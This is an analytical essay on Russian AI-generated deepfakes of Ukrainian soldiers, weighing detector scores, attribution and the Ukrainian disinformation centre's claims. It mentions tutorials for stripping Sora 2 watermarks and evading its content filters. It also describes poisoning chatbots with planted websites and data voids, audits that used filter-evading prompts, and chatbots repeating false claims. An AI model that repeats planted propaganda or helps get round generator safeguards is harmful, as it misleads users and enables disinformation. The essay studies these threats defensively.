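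Scores from different programs can also diverge widely. For the "friendly fire" video, Olenin published scores of 45% from AltFreezing and 98% from DSP-FWA, with two other programs at 71% and 82%. He described the video as a synthetic face in a real scene, which would explain a high score from DSP-FWA, which specializes in faces, and a low one from AltFreezing. A false alarm by DSP-FWA would also explain the difference, so the 98% score alone doesn't settle whether the video is fake.

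A detection program's score is more convincing when visible signs support it. VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, examined a video in which a "soldier's wife" said that half a brigade had disappeared. Almost nothing in her face moved except her lips, and Sensity AI's program gave a 99% probability that the video was AI-generated and separately detected artificial lip-syncing, according to Detector Media's *The fake video about the “disappearance of half a brigade”*.

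### Four separate conclusions

A detector score is evidence only about whether a clip is synthetic. Debunkers often also conclude that the speaker is fake, that his claim is false and that the Russian state made the video. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Sources differed in how far they accepted that a video appeal by supposed soldiers of the 117th Territorial Defence Brigade's 153rd battalion was a deepfake. In the video, the men called on Zaluzhny to remove the government. It probably dates from February 2024, since UNN's report links to a story of 8 February and Detector Media's *The Ukrainian military allegedly calls for the overthrow of the constitutional order* already refers to Zaluzhny as the former commander. The centre said the makers had used deepfake technology, but UNN's report of its statement mentions no flicker, score or original footage. Detector Media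 repeated the centre's claim, while DFRLab attributed it to the centre without confirming it.

If the brigade was right to disown the men, they are impostors, but they could just as well be actors as AI fakes. DFRLab describes another video, in which actors in Ukrainian uniforms fire at a woman and child. Investigators geolocated it to Russian-occupied territory. In a similar case, a "soldier" of the 114th Brigade called for a march on Kyiv. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake videos featuring alleged Ukrainian soldier* reports that the centre contacted the brigade, which said it had no such man. UNN's *Fake videos in the name of the 114th Brigade* calls those videos staged. For both brigades, the public evidence was mainly the brigade's denial, which cannot distinguish a deepfake from a performance. The soldiers in the 117th Brigade video were probably impostors, but nobody has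 publicly shown that AI was involved.

Whether a claim about the fighting is true depends on conditions at the front, no matter who makes it. The invented soldiers at Kupiansk claimed an encirclement and a critical shortage of ammunition. Viktor Trehubov, a spokesman for the Ukrainian forces in the area, said on television that counterattacks had pushed the Russians back in the north of the town, but that fighting continued inside it and the situation was difficult. An army spokesman has little reason to exaggerate his own side's troubles. The claim of encirclement was therefore false, though the danger was real. Trehubov's remarks did not settle whether ammunition was critically short.

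No mass surrender took place at Pokrovsk, but the city was in danger. The centre called Russian attempts to take it unsuccessful, which meant only that it had not yet fallen. Detecting the fake surrender videos did not show that the defenders were safe.

The hardest conclusion to prove is that the Russian state made a clip. OECD's incident database attributes the Pokrovsk videos to Russian actors, but its summary is labelled "AI generated" and relies on the centre's identification of the campaign, so it does not independently confirm the attribution. Kovalenko went further than most, saying that a studio called Krylya, connected to the Russian defence ministry, helped produce fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers in trenches, together with contractors related to Novorossiya TV. He said agencies working with Russian military intelligence helped spread them. Online.UA's *Russian studios, associated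 with MoD and GRU, create fake videos* presents this as an exposure of the source but gives no documents or other evidence.

ITC.ua's *Focha is a deepfake* describes how the Ukrainian programme Toronto Television investigated a network of Telegram channels behind a fictional soldier with Down syndrome and connected it to Russian intelligence. More concrete evidence comes from a criminal case about a staged video. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused a former cameraman in Odesa of paying a friend 8,000 hryvnias to play a recruitment officer for the Russian channel Ren-TV. This is only an accusation, and even if it is true, it links the video to a television channel rather than directly to the Russian state.

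Some fakes come from outside Russia. The SSU detained a hacker in Ukraine's Vinnytsia region over a fake video in which a former senior army official called for the seizure of government buildings. Detector Media found Sora-watermarked clips on Pravda TV, a Facebook page run from the Czech Republic, according to Facebook's data. Russia could have backed either one, but a video's style cannot show who paid for it.

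### The centre as an interested judge

The centre is part of the Ukrainian state, whose president and army the fakes attack, and it often relies on that army for evidence. Ukrinform's *Russians spreading fake video about “inhumane training of mobilized soldiers”* reports that the centre checked with the Defence Forces about a video that appeared to show inhumane training of mobilised men in the Chernihiv region, then called it a staged scene from occupied territory. The verdict may be correct, but the Defence Forces were the accused party, and geolocating the video would have produced far more persuasive evidence than their denial.

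Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine Uncovers Russian Propaganda* was an early Ukrainian criticism of the centre's design. It argued that the country needed an institution to model possible crises region by region, and that the government had settled for countering disinformation. It named Yermak as the main advocate of this narrower approach. A centre with that narrower task has more reason to check whether a soldier's complaint helps Russia than whether it is justified.

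Outsiders have tested some of the centre's verdicts and agreed, which is the best reply to suspicion of it. DW, the Kyiv Independent and Full Fact each added evidence about the conscript, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*, report that Sensity AI verified videos of soldiers as AI-generated. This suggests that the centre is generally reliable at recognising synthetic clips, but it gives less support to its verdicts on obscure videos that nobody else examined, or to its statements about who made them. The disputable verdicts, such as the one on the 117th Brigade, mostly concern how a video was made, which does not affect the case that the men were impostors.

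### When genuine footage is called fake

Fakes also help people deny real events, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Russia's side was seeking this advantage before the first Zelensky deepfake appeared. On 3 March 2022 Daniil Bezsonov, an official of the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk, shared a video claiming that Ukraine had passed off footage of a 2017 arms depot explosion as a missile strike on Kharkiv. ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation* identifies the video as one of a series of false debunks, which taught viewers to distrust footage of Russian strikes.

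Zelensky faced the same tactic on 12 December 2025, when he published a selfie video from the entrance to Kupiansk, about 1.15 kilometres from Russian positions. Russian bloggers and media called it old or staged, citing drone footage in which the sign behind him was much more damaged. Nasha Niva's *Two Ukrainians went to the stella in Kupyansk* (2025) notes that the phone he used had gone on sale only a few months earlier, so the video could not date from 2022, as they claimed. Two women also filmed the same place a day after his visit. The sign and the protective net were badly damaged, apparently by a later strike, but a similar drone still hung in the net. The women probably had links to the Defence Forces, but their video can still be compared with his detail by detail.

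Ukrainian officials could also benefit from the fakes, because a real soldier's complaint is easier to dismiss once the public has seen hundreds of invented soldiers complaining about their commanders. The Land Forces responded to this worry in the article that carried Kovalenko's accusation against Krylya, saying that they study all real incidents, carry out official checks and inform the public. But they are the institution the complaints are about, and it would be hard for outsiders to notice if they wrongly dismissed one. Showing exactly what is wrong with a video carries less of this risk than simply calling the complaint Russian propaganda.

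### What exposure achieved

Exposure did get videos and accounts removed. UNN's *AI-generated videos promoting the narrative of peace at any cost* reports that TikTok blocked the account behind AI clips promoting "peace at any cost" after the centre warned about them, and that the centre predicted similar pages would soon disappear. UNN's *TikTok deletes over 2600 Russian propaganda channels* reports that Kovalenko said Russia had lost more than 2,600 TikTok channels since the spring but still operated thousands. His total covers all kinds of propaganda, not only AI fakes.

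In an outside check on 9–10 September 2025, researchers at Ukraine's Institute of Mass Information (IMI) looked at popular hashtags about Ukraine and still found 30 false or manipulative videos that TikTok had promoted to users within two days. FPRI's *Ukraine and the Frontlines of the War on Disinformation* (2024) compares removing bot farms to "whack-a-mole", because finding and breaking up a farm takes far more resources than starting a new one. The fake of the crying conscript was circulating again the following summer, after the account that first posted it was gone. Ukrinform's *РФ активізує в TikTok ШІ-кампанію, спрямовану на залякування та деморалізацію українців* reports that in the last days of Kovalenko's tenure the centre was still warning of a new TikTok campaign, this time with an invented "Ukrainian blogger".

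The removals continued after he left. In November 2026, the centre said TikTok had deleted more than 90 fake videos and 20 accounts the month before. The centre was warning about AI copies of well-known journalists, and it added that some viewers never see a debunk and may come to doubt the journalists' genuine reports, according to InternetUA's *Росія використовує ШІ-копії відомих журналісток для поширення дезінформації* (2026). These are the centre's own figures, and they do not show how many people watched the videos before TikTok deleted them. UNN's *TikTok видалив понад 1000 публікацій, пов’язаних із російською "Алабугою"* (2026) describes a separate, larger removal that autumn, of more than 1,000 posts about the Russian industrial zone Alabuga.

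Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) reports that TikTok introduced the tool on 20 November 2026 for people whose faces are already well known. It may help a president or a journalist, but it offers little protection against fakes of invented soldiers.

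## What Kovalenko said the fakes were for

The centre's debunks usually give a motive in a line or two, most often demoralisation. Kovalenko gave a longer explanation in a column and in public comments. He treated the videos as part of cognitive warfare, the term he and the centre used for attacks on how people perceive, feel and decide. He argued that AI makes false witnesses easy to produce and also shows where an audience is anxious or tired, so Russia can aim the videos at those feelings. False websites can also feed the same kind of story to chatbots.

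### His argument

In *Artificial intelligence and the information war of the future*, a column for the news site LIGA.net, Kovalenko asked readers to imagine thousands of AI bots that pose as Ukrainians and spread "despair" and "betrayal" with hyper-realistic photos and videos. He also wrote that Russia was already testing neural networks that could generate fake news in real time, imitate the voices of Ukrainian soldiers and create video "testimonies".

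In May 2025, Kovalenko also described how the fakes were targeted. UNN's *Russia is "poisoning" AI language models with fakes about Ukraine* quotes him as saying that algorithms analyse millions of posts to build "emotional maps" of audiences. He said the fakes then target audiences that show anxiety, disappointment or fatigue, and called this "pinpoint psychological pressure". According to Odessa Journal's *How AI is shaping modern warfare and information battles*, the centre had recorded 191 Russian information operations involving AI since the start of that year. The article doesn't explain what the centre counted as one operation.

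In December 2025, Kovalenko said on the telethon, Ukraine's joint wartime news broadcast, that AI had made bot farms much cheaper to run and that things would get worse. He said Russia was also developing its own non-public AI tools, "probably" with Chinese support, and using them to make more realistic videos aimed mainly at the Ukrainian army. He attributed more than 67% of the comments under Ukraine's largest Telegram channels to Russian bot farms, double the 2024 share. Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025) reports the figure but does not explain how bot comments were distinguished from human ones.

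### Cheap witnesses

The claim about cost is the easiest to accept. In *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), written for the German-Austrian fact-checking network GADMO, AFP reporters found Russian-language tutorials that explained step by step how to remove the watermark of OpenAI's Sora 2 and get around its content filters. Anyone who followed them could make a fake video of a weeping soldier in an evening.

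Russia may well have secret tools, but it did not need them for the clips that investigators have traced. ISW ran commercial detection software on altered combat videos, and the software pointed to Sora and to Seedance, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Both were publicly available. The evidence for Chinese support is also thin. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that Russian-linked operators had used the Chinese model DeepSeek, but people worldwide use DeepSeek without Beijing's help.

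DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analysed 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian messages in Telegram channels used by people in the occupied territories. That makes Kovalenko's scenario of thousands of bots quite realistic, but it doesn't confirm his 67%, which concerned the big channels in the rest of Ukraine.

The centre described all of the more than 1,000 videos in Sensity AI's study as synthetic. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report more cautiously that Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos and identified a core set of 60 as manipulated with AI. All of the videos may still be synthetic, but the core set is a safer basis for conclusions about how the clips work.

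### Aimed at the tired and the anxious

Sensity's researchers concluded in *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* that the videos had three audiences. By their account, clips for Ukrainian troops show invented encirclements and officers lying about supplies, then present surrender as a reasonable way out. Clips for Ukrainian civilians and the diaspora focus on suffering and attribute it to the government or the commanders. Clips for Western viewers show exhausted soldiers and supposed underage recruits, with little about what is happening at the front. This is close to Kovalenko's description of fakes tailored to people's feelings.

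But Sensity inferred the intentions from the content. A clip about an absent commander would suit a discouraged soldier even if its maker had only read the news and not consulted a map of emotions. Sensity also sells detection software and did the research alongside "the intelligence community inside and outside Ukraine", so it is not disinterested, even if its technical findings are sound.

A simpler possible explanation for the fit is that forgers post many clips and copy the few that do well, and so end up targeting fatigue without intending to. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, the videos typically start on new or anonymous TikTok or Telegram accounts, and only those that attract views and comments move on to X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Pro-Russian military bloggers and pro-Kremlin sites pick them up later. Sensity's *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent*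 attributes the spread mainly to the platforms' algorithms, which reward emotional content, and less to central coordination.

Mass analysis of posts is possible, since Ukrainians do it themselves. The monitoring project that Korabelov.info described collected 2.5 million mentions of mobilisation, desertion and related subjects in six weeks of early 2026. But none of the outside studies shows Russians using such analysis to choose a fake's subject or audience. Kovalenko may have had intelligence on this that he couldn't publish.

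The three clips in Hromadske's May 2026 investigation, about a soldier kept from home, draft dodgers and a war without end, fit the idea of targeting in one respect, because they all touched existing grievances. Euromaidan Press places them in a longer history that includes a network of 2,000 fake TikTok accounts, which the Ukrainian outlet Texty had found pushing an anti-mobilisation hashtag in mid-2024. It says the new elements in 2026 were mass production and the choice of speakers with some authority.

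The three clips, which together had nearly 1.9 million views, fit less well with the argument of Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli, that the danger now lies in thousands of videos for small audiences, where "no single clip needs to go viral to be effective". But Hromadske picked them because they had succeeded, so they can't show how a typical fake performs. Neither study shows whether a few widely viewed fakes matter more than a steady supply of fakes with small audiences.

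### False sites for chatbots

Kovalenko's May 2025 statement also described the "poisoning" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He said Russia generates masses of fake websites, news portals and pseudo-analysis, and uses search engine optimisation to make them visible to the algorithms. The aim is to get ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or another chatbot to repeat claims about "Nazi Ukraine" or American biological weapons. A user who would distrust a stranger on Telegram might believe the same story from a chatbot.

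NewsGuard had published the best-known evidence two months before. It reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

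Part of the gap comes from the questions. The audit's researchers complained that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, almost all the Pravda citations came in reply to very specific questions on subjects that reputable outlets had written little about, such as supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They call this lack of coverage a data void, in which a search returns the propaganda site because there is hardly anything else to find.

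This weakens Kovalenko's claim but doesn't disprove it, because he described what the Russians were trying to do and the audit measured how often it worked. A planted site would also have its best chance in a data void. But the test used only English, and the chatbots have all changed since.

Later audits do not establish the rate because they measure different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers to questions about the invasion, in five languages, cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but citing state media is not the same as repeating a planted lie. Riddle, a Russia analysis site, notes that the subject mattered much more than the language in this study, with questions about NATO or peace talks bringing up pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about refugees.

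In May 2025, the month of Kovalenko's statement, Claude gave false information on three of 45 prompts about Pravda network claims, and cited no Pravda site in those answers. NewsGuard reported that Claude did clearly worse in 2026, when it vouched for a fabricated report in the French magazine Le Point. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate of false information at more than 28% for 11 leading chatbots, but it tested false claims about the news in general, so the figure is little evidence of how often chatbots repeat claims planted by Russia.

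In his column, he also worried that governments can build an ideology into chatbots, citing China, where models such as Baidu's ERNIE censor questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan. Having its own models might not make Ukraine safer. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models built on a common base and adapted for different language communities, asking about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model put up the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

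### Kupiansk, December 2025

Putin had already claimed to have captured Kupiansk when Zelensky filmed himself at the town's entrance on 12 December 2025. TASS, the Russian state news agency, circulated a claim that the video was a deepfake or that Zelensky had recorded it in advance. The claim came from Vasyl Prozorov, a former officer of Ukraine's security service who fled to Moscow in 2019, and he offered no evidence.

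Russian Telegram channels posted footage of Zelensky in front of a green screen, supposedly at Lucasfilm, the American studio behind Star Wars. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk* traced the footage to a video that the Founders Forum had put on YouTube in June 2022. The footage was genuine, but it showed Zelensky in a Kyiv studio, recording a hologram for four European technology festivals. Propagandists had used it once before, to argue that he had fled the country.

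On 19 December Kovalenko said that Russian propagandists had the task of spreading two lies: that Zelensky had not been in Kupiansk and that Russia controlled the town. He said they were making AI videos to spread these lies and sometimes left the generator's watermark on them. He wrote that "this is all a battle for the Western information space" and that Russia "has no strategic victories but lies to Americans that it does". The centre said that Ukrainian forces held over 90% of the town.

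The age of Zelensky's phone and the two women's video from the next day are good evidence that the visit took place. The visit does not establish the 90% figure, since a man standing at the entrance proves only that Ukraine could reach the entrance. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fakes about Kupiansk* (2025) does not identify any of the watermarked clips, so readers cannot use it to check Kovalenko's strongest piece of evidence.

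His emphasis on the West was new. About a week earlier he had told the telethon that AI videos were aimed mainly at the Ukrainian army. The centre had also said that the main goal of that autumn's TikTok videos, in which fake soldiers described collapsing defences and indifferent commanders, was to put psychological pressure on servicemen. These statements are compatible if they refer to different clips. A fake about who held Kupiansk could more easily mislead an American official than Ukrainian troops in the town, who could see for themselves. Claims about indifferent commanders matter much more to the men who might serve under them than to American voters.

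Some clips may serve both purposes, as the centre had already said of the Pokrovsk videos. According to Vlahčević Lisinski, the Russian influence network Storm-1516 had published 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, mostly that Ukraine was ruining Europe. The claims had 274 million views. These were not soldier clips, but they make it easy to believe that soldier clips are also meant to influence Western opinion.

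Kovalenko said less about Russians as an audience. Christopher Nehring, a disinformation researcher, told AFP that the soldier clips were also meant to show viewers in Russia a weak Ukraine and a strong Russia. But Alice Lee of NewsGuard said that videos posted on TikTok and YouTube are probably for people outside Russia, because Russians need a VPN to reach those sites.

### Faked captures of towns

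On 9 November 2026, six weeks after Kovalenko left office, the Financial Times reported that Russian units were using AI videos to fake the capture of Ukrainian towns. In one clip, which the Russian defence ministry circulated, a soldier waves a flag from the window of a ruined building in Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. Commanders had told Putin in October that the town had fallen, and he announced it publicly. Nearly three weeks later Ukrainian forces still held their lines there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, noticed that the flag suddenly jumps, as if its other edge were now attached to the pole, and ruled out compression as the cause.

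The newspaper drew on ISW's count of 35 suspected videos. Detection software rated at least ten of these as fake with high confidence, and ISW thinks the true total is higher than 35. The background is often real. Russians appear to film a village near the front and use AI to add the soldier and the flag. Analysts normally check such footage by matching the buildings to a map, but when the background is real, a match confirms only the location, not that a Russian soldier was there.

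In one episode very close to what Kovalenko had described, Russia told Americans about a victory it had not won while AI footage of that victory circulated. On 3 July 2026 Putin met his commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostiantynivka, another town in the Donetsk region. At least four suspected or confirmed AI videos of flags in the town appeared that day and the next. On 4 July Putin's aide Yuriy Ushakov said that Putin had stressed the town's capture in a phone call with Donald Trump.

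There is much weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow assigned the work. ISW calls the flag videos a "grassroots" effort by military bloggers and at least ten regiments and brigades, and suggests that certain units wanted to convince their superiors that they had met deadlines. One blogger credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with taking seven settlements more than ten kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Russian source told the Financial Times that a colonel boasts to a general, who repeats the claim to the commander-in-chief, by which time the troops may already be retreating.

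The army has also reportedly punished people for the fakes. After a July video from Bilyi Kolodyaz in which the soldier was far too large and then vanished, a Russian source claimed that the regiment's commander had lost his post. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays a similar report from December about a regiment near Dobropillia. An army is unlikely to dismiss officers for carrying out its own campaign, unless they did it badly. But the defence ministry reposted several of the clips, so it used fakes that it may not have ordered.

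Kovalenko was therefore right that Russia invents victories and illustrates them with AI, and the July call supports his view that Americans are among the intended audience. But the flag videos began only in June 2026, so they can't show who made the Kupiansk clips six months earlier. His remark that Russia has no strategic victories is a judgement about the war that video analysis can't confirm.

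### Who made the soldier clips

Investigators know less about the origin of the videos of weeping and surrendering soldiers. AFP examined more than 70 accounts for GADMO that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Pablo Maristany de las Casas, who also wrote the chatbot study, told AFP that the creators "carefully erase" their tracks and that the accounts did not necessarily act together. Lee found the videos suspiciously similar across platforms and languages but saw no clear evidence of coordination. NBC News also could not establish who was behind the Sora clips it examined, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*.

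Some of the makers may just want money, as Lee also suggested. War fakes can attract large audiences. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used synthetic presenters and invented headlines, including one about the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. Pro-Ukrainian accounts also post AI clips, in which "Russian soldiers" complain about their equipment. The existence of a fake soldier video is therefore poor evidence that Moscow ordered it.

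The link to the Russian state is stronger for the clips' distribution than for their production. AFP found them on Rezident, a Telegram channel that poses as a Ukrainian insider. The analysis firm OpenMinds places the channel in a group reportedly connected to the 85th centre of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. A state that can pick up useful fakes from volunteers and profiteers has less need to make its own. It can also deny involvement more easily, as Sophie Williams-Dunning argues in RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026). That deniability explains why proof is scarce, but it doesn't prove that the state was involved. Outside investigators could not confirm anything as specific as Kovalenko's accusation against the Krylya studio.

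### Whether the fakes changed minds

None of these studies measured whether a clip changed anyone's beliefs or a soldier's willingness to fight. Hromadske counted views. Sensity described intended effects and argues that the operations need only repetition, plausibility and fatigue, not mass belief or viral success. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Ukrainians would be tired after more than four years of full-scale war even without deepfakes, so their fatigue isn't evidence that the deepfakes work.

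To test the clips' effect properly, researchers would need to show them to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare the two groups' trust in the army or support for the war. Even this would miss the slow, cumulative effect that Sensity has in mind. Experts such as the social psychologist Roland Imhoff have explained to AFP why images of exhaustion might wear people down, and their explanation is a reason to run the experiment.

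The best evidence on the fakes' effect concerns doubt. According to Ukrinform, the centre interprets the Sensity study as showing that Russia's ultimate goal is the liar's dividend. Twomey and colleagues studied tweets about deepfakes from the first months of the full-scale war. Lero's *First ever study of wartime deepfakes reveals their impact on news media* says that much of the misinformation they found was real footage labelled as fake. People were plainly expressing the kind of doubt the centre feared, but tweets can't show that fakes caused it. The centre's own warnings are meant to raise awareness of deepfakes, and the researchers cautioned that such efforts may themselves undermine trust in genuine videos.

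### Remedies

Kovalenko said more about the threat than about how to counter it. In May 2025 he described the centre's use of machine learning to find odd patterns in messages, bots that post in sync and artificially boosted Telegram channels. According to Odessa Journal, Ukraine was gradually dismantling the networks it exposed this way. In December he gave TikTok some credit for filtering content by keyword. Both measures target distribution, which is sensible if fakes cost almost nothing to produce.

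ISW, in a primer on Russian cognitive warfare, argues that debunking falsehoods one by one is not enough and that governments should focus on the conclusions Russia wants them to reach. For the Kupiansk and Kostiantynivka fakes, that conclusion would be that a Russian victory is inevitable. The researchers who blamed data voids want more reliable reporting available where chatbots now find only propaganda. Anait Khoperiya, Kovalenko's successor as acting head, has co-written a paper on regulation. Marushchak, Petrov and Khoperiya (2025) acknowledge that rules against disinformation conflict with freedom of speech, and that it is still unclear which rules of international law apply.
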